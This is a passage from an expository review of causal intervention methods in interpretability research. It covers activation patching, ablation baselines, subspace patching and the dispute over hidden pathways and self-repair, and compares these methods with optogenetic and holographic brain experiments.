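f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing))

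where m is the logit difference and "nothing" means that the experimenter has replaced every component. They calculate f for circuits of different sizes, so a method scores well if it finds small circuits that preserve the behaviour. They warn that the second input largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, for example, the circuit has to distinguish the correct name from a random name, which may be easier than producing the correct name among all possible words.

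*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) repeated an extended version of this benchmark with zeros in place of patched activations. Its own method for finding circuits still performed well, but several methods that had done well with patching did much worse. These methods estimate each component's importance from gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes, and setting an activation to zero can be a large change. A ranking of methods for finding circuits therefore applies only to the replacement used in the test.

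Scores also need adjusting when removed activations are replaced with zeros instead of patched. On one of this benchmark's measures, a useless circuit scores about 0 under patching, because the patched activations push the network towards the other input's answer. With zeros, the network has no information about either answer and is right about half the time, so a useless circuit scores about 0.5. *Matryoshka attribution* doubles the score and subtracts 1, so that a useless circuit again scores about 0.

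## When do patched activations mislead?

A patched activation comes from a real input but is inserted among activations from another, and the combination may never occur naturally. If the output changes as expected, an experimenter may credit the patched component with a role it does not normally play.

### Natural parts, unnatural whole

The proof by Grant and colleagues starts with the simple case of a pair of activations that always lies on or inside a circle of radius r. One input puts the pair at the circle's rightmost point, and another puts it at the top. An experimenter combines the first activation from the rightmost point with the second from the top. The new pair is r to the right of the centre and r above it, so its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41% further out than the furthest natural state.

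The general proof shows that, for any number of activations, patching individual ones always gives a natural state only if every combination of their natural values is natural. If the set of natural states has no gaps or dents, some patches will land outside it unless it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The proof does not show how common those patches are or how far outside they land.

An unnatural state can also produce exactly the answer the experimenter expected. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, the sign of y determines the network's decision:

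y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

For natural inputs, h₁ always equals h₂, so their effects cancel and y depends only on h₃ and h₄. One input gives the activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = 1. Another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second input into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and changes y to −1, the second input's output. This suggests that h₂ encodes the answer, although h₁ cancels its effect in every natural state. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real networks.

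### Measurements in language models

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move language models from their natural states.

| Method | How it changes a state | Size of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions | 100 contexts, at four positions in each text |
| Sparse autoencoder | Replaces the activations with a reconstruction built from learned features, few of which are active at once | 2,000 states |
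| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Learns directions in state space, then copies only the part of a state that lies along them | 1,000 states |

Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance points must move to turn one cloud into another. For all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural ones than a second set of natural states was. Yet earlier studies had found that such interventions often change the model's behaviour as intended, and Grant and colleagues stress that the distances alone do not invalidate those studies.

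### A patch that works through a silent unit

A small circuit shows how a successful patch can mislead. It has four inputs and three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The circuit adds the three activations and assigns the input to class A if the total is above zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural examples. The average of the A examples minus the average of the B examples is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this difference to each B example.

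| State | Inputs | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A example | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A example | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| First B example | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second B example | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B example, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B example, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

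The patch changes the output from B to A for both B examples. In the second B example, it activates u₁, as the first A example does. In the first, it works only through u₃, which is silent in all four natural examples. An experimenter who looked only at the output would count both as successes.

Grant and colleagues then move the patched state to the nearest point on the line between the two A examples. This silences u₃ and returns the total to zero, which they take as confirmation that the patch worked only because it left the natural range. The check is flawed because the nearest point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two A examples, and the circuit does not classify that average as A. The second patched example moves to the same point and also loses its A classification, although it never used u₃.

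### Harmless changes, hidden pathways and dormant changes

Some departures from the natural range are harmless because they don't affect later layers. If the next layer depends only on the sum of two activations, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second doesn't change its output. In general, if a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, adding any v for which Wv = 0 to h doesn't change the result. A later layer might also depend only on whether an activation is positive or negative, in which case changing the activation's size but not its sign has no effect.

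Other departures activate a hidden pathway, such as unit u₃. A hidden pathway is a part of the network that is inactive in all natural states of the relevant kind but becomes active under an intervention.

A patch can also cause a dormant change, which has no visible effect in the contexts the experimenter tests but alters behaviour in others. To illustrate this, Grant and colleagues add a final layer to their circuit, with a third class, C, and a number v that depends on the context. The network chooses the class with the highest score, and A wins ties:

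- A scores u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃.
- B always scores 0.25.
- C scores u₃ + v − 1.

For the first patched B example, A and B both score 0.25, and C scores v − 0.5. The network answers A if v is 0.5, as the experimenter intended, but answers C if v is 1. It would answer C on a natural example only if v exceeded 1.25. Ruling out dormant changes would require testing every context, which is rarely possible.

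### Training patches to stay near natural states

DAS normally learns its directions by rewarding patches that produce the right output, even if they create unnatural states. Grant and colleagues add a second term to the training loss:

L = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

Here ĥ is the patched state, and h* is the average of natural states in which the variables have the values the patch should produce. The first term of the loss penalises distance between ĥ and h*, and the second rewards alignment in their directions.

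In a seven-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight moved patched states closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. On artificial data with ten classes, the researchers also tested a version that considers only the directions thought to carry the variables. Training with this term instead of the usual one reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes with a different spacing. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

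Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested the second version only in simple settings and that it suppresses harmless departures along with harmful ones. Bringing states closer together does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. h* is also an average, so it may itself be unnatural, like the average A example in their circuit.

### The dispute over subspace patching

DAS is an example of subspace patching, which copies only the part of a state that lies along chosen directions. It can find a variable that a network spreads over many units, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that it can also create an "interpretability illusion". In their example, a network copies its input x to its output through three units:

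- Unit 1 equals x, but the output ignores it.
- Unit 2 is always 0, although the output would count it twice if it became active.
- Unit 3 equals x, and the output counts it once.

An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second state into the first along the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally adds 2 to each of those units. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying unit 3 from the second state would also give 5. So the direction seems to carry the variable, although neither of its units affects the output without patching.

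Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that does not affect later layers, then patching again. Removing unit 1 leaves only unit 2, which is 0 for both inputs, so the effect disappears.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the formal version of this test can reject a good explanation. The output also stays the same under some combinations of changes, such as lowering unit 2 by 1 while raising unit 3 by 2. Removing all such combinations from the direction of unit 3, the unit that carries x, leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so unit 3 would count as an illusion under this test as well.

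That result depends on the length of the vector. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect, but the same procedure also restores the full effect of the misleading direction, so in this tiny network the formal test cannot distinguish the two directions in either version.

Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from real models. Patching along the directions that Makelov and colleagues learned in MLP layers produced the intended answer on at most 4.2% of trials in Wang and colleagues' name task, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the original problems. Wu and colleagues saw this low accuracy as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on changes in the logit difference, which can be large even when the answer stays the same.

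*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, which involves no learning. In the three-unit network, copying units 1 and 2 in full gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, which exposes the problem.

Patching part of a state can change the output more than patching the whole state, because the rest of the change can have the opposite effect. Suppose switching inputs changes a state by (1, 0), and the output rises by the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole state raises the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) moves the state by about (0.854, 0.354), which raises the output by about 1.21. The extra effect comes from moving the second coordinate, which switching inputs never changes.

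Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching a direction learned by DAS often has a larger effect than patching the whole state. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B classified a film as "terrible" or "great" from a review. Copying the whole state at the review's verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of switching the entire input, while copying only the DAS direction at the same place had 86%. Across six small models, the DAS patch had the larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places, though usually by less than in this example.

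Much of the excess came from the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects and so favours directions that overshoot. The researchers also trained DAS to match the effect of switching the input. They tested this at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state is equivalent to switching the input, and the typical error was 3%. With the usual objective, the median effect in each model was 1.6 to 3 times too large. A stronger effect is therefore not evidence that a direction isolates a variable better.

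### Planting hidden pathways

Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison shows when a learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state, but not whether it uses a hidden pathway. To test for this, Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) added artificial pathways to four language models with 124 million to seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' normal answers. After each successful patch, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off. If the answer flipped back, the patch had worked through an added pathway rather than the model's normal mechanism.

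DAS often found the planted pathways. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on pathways that drove individual units outside their natural range. When the choice was between "is" and "are", the share ranged from less than 1% to 76%. The models' own signal was stronger in that task, which gave DAS an alternative to the planted pathways.

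How far a patched state was from natural ones did not identify these false successes. In the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance for every model, because false successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. This is a serious problem for any remedy that only keeps the patched state close to natural ones at the site of the patch.

A test on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each unit in those layers to the range of values it takes in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much support for the answer disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed units out of range. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the test scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also accounted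 for combinations of units did better in most cases.

Liu and Chen then tested models without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successes with standard patching methods depended strongly on units outside their natural range. They also ran DAS with the most obvious directions excluded, to push it toward alternatives. In Pythia-6.9B, none of 2,232 successes showed this dependence. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on the "is" or "are" task did, all from patches at the last word.

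The 2026 results partly support each side of the dispute. Optimisation uses hidden pathways when they are easy to use, as Makelov and colleagues feared, but Liu and Chen found little sign of this with standard methods in ordinary models. The second finding is limited because the same test detected at most 2.6% of planted cases in which every unit stayed within its range.

Liu and Chen also penalised unnatural activity in later layers during training. In GPT-2, at least 98% of DAS's successful pronoun patches had depended mainly on out-of-range pathways. The penalty cut that share to under 5%, though modestly fewer patches succeeded. But when they excluded the directions that carried the genuine signal, almost all of the remaining successful patches still used the planted pathways.

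### Why later layers seem to compensate

The backup that Wang and colleagues saw among attention heads also occurs between whole layers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and so might be expected to encourage backups.

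In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of this self-repair to normalisation, which rescales the running total before the model calculates its output. If ablation makes the total smaller, rescaling enlarges what remains. They estimated that this replaced about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but the amount varied greatly between texts.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that much of this apparent repair does not require a backup to switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge statements true or false. They identified one or two units in each model that carried about half of the effect, then set those units to a range of values. They express each value v as a dose:

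λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Here a is the unit's activation for the original statement, a′ is its activation for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and m is their midpoint. A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the signal that distinguishes the statements, and −1 reverses it.

For example, a unit's activation might be 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner. Replacing the 4 with the mean, 3, gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero (zero ablation) gives a dose of −3, which reverses the signal and triples its size. Zero ablation of the 2 gives a dose of +3, which triples the signal without reversing it.

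Ahmad and colleagues measured how the contribution E of later components varied with the dose, and fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = c + γλ

A component is a counterweight if its slope, γ, is negative, meaning that its contribution rises as the original signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. One counterweight in Gemma opposed the model's answer during normal operation, opposed it less as the signal weakened, and supported it at stronger doses. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well.

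A backup that switched on only after a failure would have produced a step or a bend instead of a straight line. The evidence comes from one kind of question and one position in the text, and the relationship is linear only between −1 and 1. Ahmad and colleagues also analysed the name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, all acting as counterweights.

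In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues explain why a head's importance depends on what the other heads are doing. For one name-copying head, denoising raised the logit difference by 2.575, but noising lowered it by only 0.294. The gap, −2.281, is an interaction effect, which measures how the rest of the network changes the head's influence. Interactions can grow as the clean and patched activations move further apart, but they disappear if later layers add the separate effects.

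Interactions can also make a larger ablation less harmful than a smaller one. Replacing the activations of all 26 heads in the name circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing those of all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference when the circuit was intact but lowered it when the circuit was disabled.

The same study complicates the idea of backup heads. Three of the four heads that most resembled backups for the name-copying heads had almost the same effect whether or not the name-copying heads were ablated. Another head switched from harming performance to helping it when they were ablated, as one would expect if it normally offset their effect. Testing heads one at a time would not have revealed these differences.

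### The claim decides which departures matter

Grant and colleagues argue that whether a departure from natural activity is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. It does not matter that one example uses u₃ if the claim is only that a patch can make their circuit answer A, but the result is misleading if the claim is that the circuit recognises natural A examples in this way.

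A change in activations can matter for a more detailed claim even if it doesn't affect later layers. If those layers depend only on the sum of two activations, adding 1 to one and subtracting 1 from the other has no effect on them, but it changes what each activation contributes. An experimenter can disregard this when studying the layer as a whole, but not when studying individual connections. Sometimes researchers move activations outside their natural range on purpose, for example to check that a change in a particular direction doesn't affect later layers.

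Whether Wu and colleagues are right to object to the word "illusion" also depends on what the patch is meant to show. They consider a confirmed dormant pathway an interesting discovery about what a network can do. Liu and Chen agree that such a pathway may be acceptable evidence that a direction can control behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that direction. For claims about normal operation, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any departure from normal activity that affects later layers and repeating the patch in different contexts.

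## How closely do brain experiments and network interventions correspond?

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) directly compares how neuroscientists and researchers studying artificial networks remove or replace activity. The brain methods it discusses are lesions, magnetic stimulation and silencing with light. The network methods replace an activation with zero, its mean, a noisy version of itself or its value on another input. The paper describes swapping internal activity between two inputs as a more sophisticated test that is "often technically infeasible" in brains, though it cites two attempts.

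He and colleagues do not match each brain experiment to a particular replacement value. Researchers often leave the choice of value implicit, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out. The table below therefore pairs experiments with specific values, though its pairings for average rates and random trials are inferences from how the methods work.

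| Brain experiment | Network intervention | What matches | What does not match | Has anyone done it in a brain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing cells | Zero ablation | Both remove the signal and any constant part of the activity | Silence is the lowest rate a cell can have, but zero may be a typical value for an activation | Yes, routinely |
| Holding cells at their average rate | Mean ablation | Both aim to keep the constant part and remove the signal | Light controls an average over time, while mean ablation fixes each chosen activation exactly | Partly, by adjusting light in response to firing |
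| Imposing a pattern from a random other trial | Resample ablation | Both supply a natural pattern with the wrong signal | The cells' own activity usually continues | Loosely: Roeder and colleagues gave patients patterns derived from the wrong category of image |
| Playing back one chosen condition during another | Activation patching | Both test whether a particular difference affects the output | The cells' own activity usually continues, and playback restores only some features of the pattern | Roughly: Robinson and colleagues drove reward-zone place cells in the middle of the track |

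Even the most familiar pair, silencing and zero ablation, can differ. In most models in the study of grammatical agreement, the units' average activation was close to zero, so setting them to zero was more like holding a cell at its average rate than silencing it.

### Holding firing at its average

Newman, Fong and colleagues (2015), in *Optogenetic feedback control of neural activity*, came close to mean ablation with a system called the optoclamp. It measures the firing rate of a group of neurons and continually adjusts two colours of light, one that excites the cells and one that suppresses them, to keep the rate at a target. In seven cultures of cortical neurons, it succeeded in 71 of 77 one-minute trials.

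Newman and colleagues then used a simpler version to separate two possible causes of increased excitability. When a drug blocks excitatory signals between neurons for many hours, the neurons receive less input and fire less. Either change might make them more excitable. The researchers blocked the signals for 24 hours but used light to keep the neurons firing at their earlier rate. After they removed the drug, spontaneous firing still rose 21% to 273% above its original level in all four cultures, so the increase in excitability did not require a fall in firing.

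The optoclamp controls less than mean ablation does. It holds a group's average firing rate fixed, but the pattern in which the cells fire together can still vary. An irregular sequence of pulses lowered the cells' synchrony by about 18% compared with regular square pulses, at the same average rate.

The control system also acts slowly. In anaesthetised rats, Newman and colleagues controlled the background firing of individual cells in the thalamus while moving the animals' whiskers. The system averaged firing over roughly a second and preserved the fine timing of the spikes evoked by the whisker movements. The researchers intended this, but mean ablation would have removed that timing information. If a cell fires at 20 or 40 spikes per second depending on a half-second stimulus, a system this slow could keep the cell's long-term average near 30 and still leave much of the difference between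 stimuli.

*All-optical closed-loop voltage clamp for precise control of muscles and neurons* describes another way to set a cell's state. In the worm *C. elegans*, the system reads a cell's voltage from its fluorescence and uses light to hold the voltage at a chosen level. Light stimulation that isn't adjusted to the cell's response allows "perturbation, but not true control", because cells and circuits can quickly adapt to it.

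### Adding activity and replacing it

Most holographic experiments add spikes to the chosen cells' ongoing activity, so they are more like adding a vector to a network's activations, as mean-difference patching does, than like activation patching. If h is the current activity and h* is the pattern the experimenter wants, activation patching replaces h with h*, while adding a vector v produces h + v, which equals h* only if v = h* − h.

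Suppose two cells fire 3 and 9 spikes when a mouse sees a horizontal grating, and 9 and 3 when it sees a vertical one. An experimenter tries to impose the vertical pattern while the mouse is looking at the horizontal grating. If the light simply adds spikes, the possible results are:

| Intervention | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 |
| Add the whole vertical pattern, (9, 3) | 12 | 12 |
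| Add only the missing spikes, (6, 0) | 9 | 9 |
| Replace the activity with the vertical pattern | 9 | 3 |

Both additions leave the two cells firing equally, which favours neither orientation. The mouse might then fail to report a vertical grating even if its brain reads orientation from these two cells. The experimenter would have to remove six spikes from cell 2 to complete the replacement, but excitatory light can't remove spikes.

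Adding activity comes closer to replacing it when the chosen cells are nearly silent. Shin and colleagues, like Abdeladim and colleagues, stimulated visual cortex with no image on the screen, so they had less activity to overwrite. By contrast, Robinson and colleagues' stimulation probably left the hippocampus with signals for two places at once.

Adding the right average difference would still give the wrong spike count on individual trials. If cell 1 fires 5 spikes instead of 3, adding 6 gives 11 instead of 9. The cell's natural fluctuations remain, along with any correlations they have with other cells' activity.

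*A causal inference approach of monosynapses from spike trains* (2024) simulates stimulating a neuron with injected current or light. An ideal intervention would randomly set whether the neuron fires at each moment, so its spikes would no longer tend to coincide with another neuron's just because both receive the same input. In the simulation, however, strong correlations from shared input remained. An experimenter who treated all the stimulated neuron's spikes as random could therefore mistake the effect of shared input for an effect of the neuron.

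Randomising the light still shows what the light causes. Attributing the effect to a particular firing rate is harder, because the experimenter can influence that rate but not set it directly. Jazayeri and Afraz therefore recommend treating causal claims about such variables as a matter of degree.

Combining excitation with suppression would bring brain experiments closer to patching. Zhang and colleagues have demonstrated part of what this requires. Besides running the sandpaper experiment, they used their real-time system to measure the orientation preferences of visual cortex cells and then immediately suppress selected visual responses.

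Researchers who study artificial networks also sometimes add or amplify activity, which can push it far from its usual strength. Grant and colleagues point out that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. This raises the same concern as driving neurons well above their natural firing rates.

### Repeating a trial and rerunning a network

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that most artificial networks have no internal noise. An experimenter can run the same input twice, change one activation the second time, and attribute the entire difference in output to that change. Learning whether the effect holds for other inputs still takes many runs.

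A mouse never has exactly the same trial twice, so neuroscientists have to compare averages. Suppose silencing lowers the share of correct responses from 70% to 60%. With 180 independent trials with silencing and 180 without, the standard error of the difference is 5 percentage points, so even this fairly large effect is only two standard errors from zero. Running that many trials also gives the brain time to adapt, as it apparently did in Fetsch and colleagues' longest sessions.

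Repeating the stimulation doesn't guarantee the same activity either. Newman and colleagues recorded the changing light that had kept a culture's firing at its target. When they replayed it to the same culture without feedback, it failed to hold the firing steady. An artificial network with fixed weights would have responded the same way both times.

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists other advantages of artificial networks. Researchers can record every unit, read the strength of every connection, and return later to the same unit. Different laboratories can also study the same model, whereas no two animals have the same neurons.

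Complete access to a network makes it easier to discover how an intervention worked. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, could not have run Liu and Chen's test of later layers because they could image only a small share of the nearby neurons. Lindsay adds that neuroscientists often attribute puzzling results to unrecorded inputs or changes in the animal's state. Researchers studying a network can't do this, so if they still don't understand it, their methods of analysis may be at fault.

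Timing also limits the comparison. In the cortex, feedback can change a pattern while the experimenter is still imposing it, whereas in a network without loops, later layers cannot alter an activation the experimenter set earlier in the same run. Recurrent artificial networks also have feedback, so they are a better comparison for questions about it.

### Compensation within a run and over days

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare the recovery of birdsong after a lesion with self-repair in language models. In both cases, the result of an intervention depends on what the targeted part does and how the rest of the system responds. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it affects behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs).

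The comparison supports this distinction, but finches and language models recover differently. The finches' recovery took hours to days and probably depended on cells adjusting their excitability. A language model compensates for a missing attention head within a single run, without any change to its weights. A closer network equivalent would be to remove a component and let the remaining units adjust their thresholds until they regained their usual activity.

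Another experiment that Hu and colleagues discuss is more like self-repair. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in a motor area on both sides of its brain predicts which movement it will make. When Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced the area on one side, the predictive activity returned quickly after the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, it had not returned by the end of the waiting period. This suggests that after one side was silenced, the intact side restored its predictive activity.

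This recovery happens within a trial, which leaves little time for connections to change. An experimenter who silenced only one side could underestimate the area's importance, as can happen with backup heads. But the silenced cells themselves recovered once they could fire again, whereas an ablated head stays at its replacement value for the whole run, so any compensation has to come from other components.

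### What each field has borrowed

The idea of disabling components in artificial networks came from neuroscience. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) describes causal methods for studying these networks as inspired by lesion studies, but more precise and fully reversible. He and colleagues recommend testing for double dissociations. Li and Subramani's results show why this is useful, since removing another task's circuit often harmed performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit.

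Borrowing methods from neuroscience also brings their problems. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that many studies use ablation or patching to find a component that matters, then treat its location as an explanation. They note, for example, that finding the layers of a language model that carry a fact does not reliably tell researchers where to intervene to change it. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in speech, but understood them better only after proposing the computations that each part performs.

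Research on artificial networks can also help neuroscience. He and colleagues suggest that neuroscientists use sparse autoencoders to separate the features that a group of neurons jointly represents. Lindsay proposes testing neuroscientists' methods on artificial networks, where researchers can quickly check any conclusion with another experiment. According to Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, Lindsay and Bau (2023) also argue that neuroscience's tools need such tests.

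Lindsay imagines a network that recognises handwritten digits in noisy images. A researcher might use a statistical method to separate activity related to the digit from activity related to the noise. If the separation is correct, removing the noise-related activity should improve recognition. Lindsay would give the method the highest grade only if an experiment confirmed such a prediction.

Lindsay describes several studies of artificial networks in which the strength of a unit's tuning was a poor guide to its importance for the task. Neuroscientists often choose ensembles by their tuning, so they may leave out weakly tuned cells that contribute to the behaviour.

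### Are artificial networks a fair test?

Methods that work on artificial networks may fail in brains. Lindsay argues that the network need not work like a brain, as long as it meets the assumptions of the method being tested. Those assumptions are harder to meet for perturbation methods than for many kinds of data analysis, because noise, missing recordings and imprecise stimulation are central to the problem.

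Researchers could simulate the limits of a holographic experiment in a network by hiding most of its units, making its activity noisy and only increasing the activations of a few visible units. They could then compare the code this simulation suggests with the results of exact patching in the full network. Lindsay warns that how researchers add noise to a network can strongly affect the results, so they would need to try several ways of adding it.

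Lindsay disagrees with Vilas and colleagues about whether researchers should know in advance how the test network works. Lindsay prefers trained networks whose workings are unknown, because researchers who know the answer may steer the analysis towards it. Vilas and colleagues suggest trying methods on systems whose design is known, and want tests that would probably expose a wrong explanation.

Liu and Chen's experiments suggest that misleading interventions are easier to detect in networks whose design is already known. They could tell that DAS had used the wrong pathway because they had planted that pathway themselves. In an unfamiliar network, the same patch could have confirmed the researcher's prediction and received Lindsay's highest grade. Unfamiliar networks are still useful for testing whether a method can discover a mechanism that nobody expected.

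Lindsay has since proposed combining the study of brains and artificial networks into one field called "neural systems understanding", and told The Transmitter that neuroscience would probably benefit most. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes neuroscience and machine learning as partly swapping aims. Some neuroscientists now judge models by how well they predict neural responses, while some machine-learning researchers look for the mechanisms behind a model's predictions.
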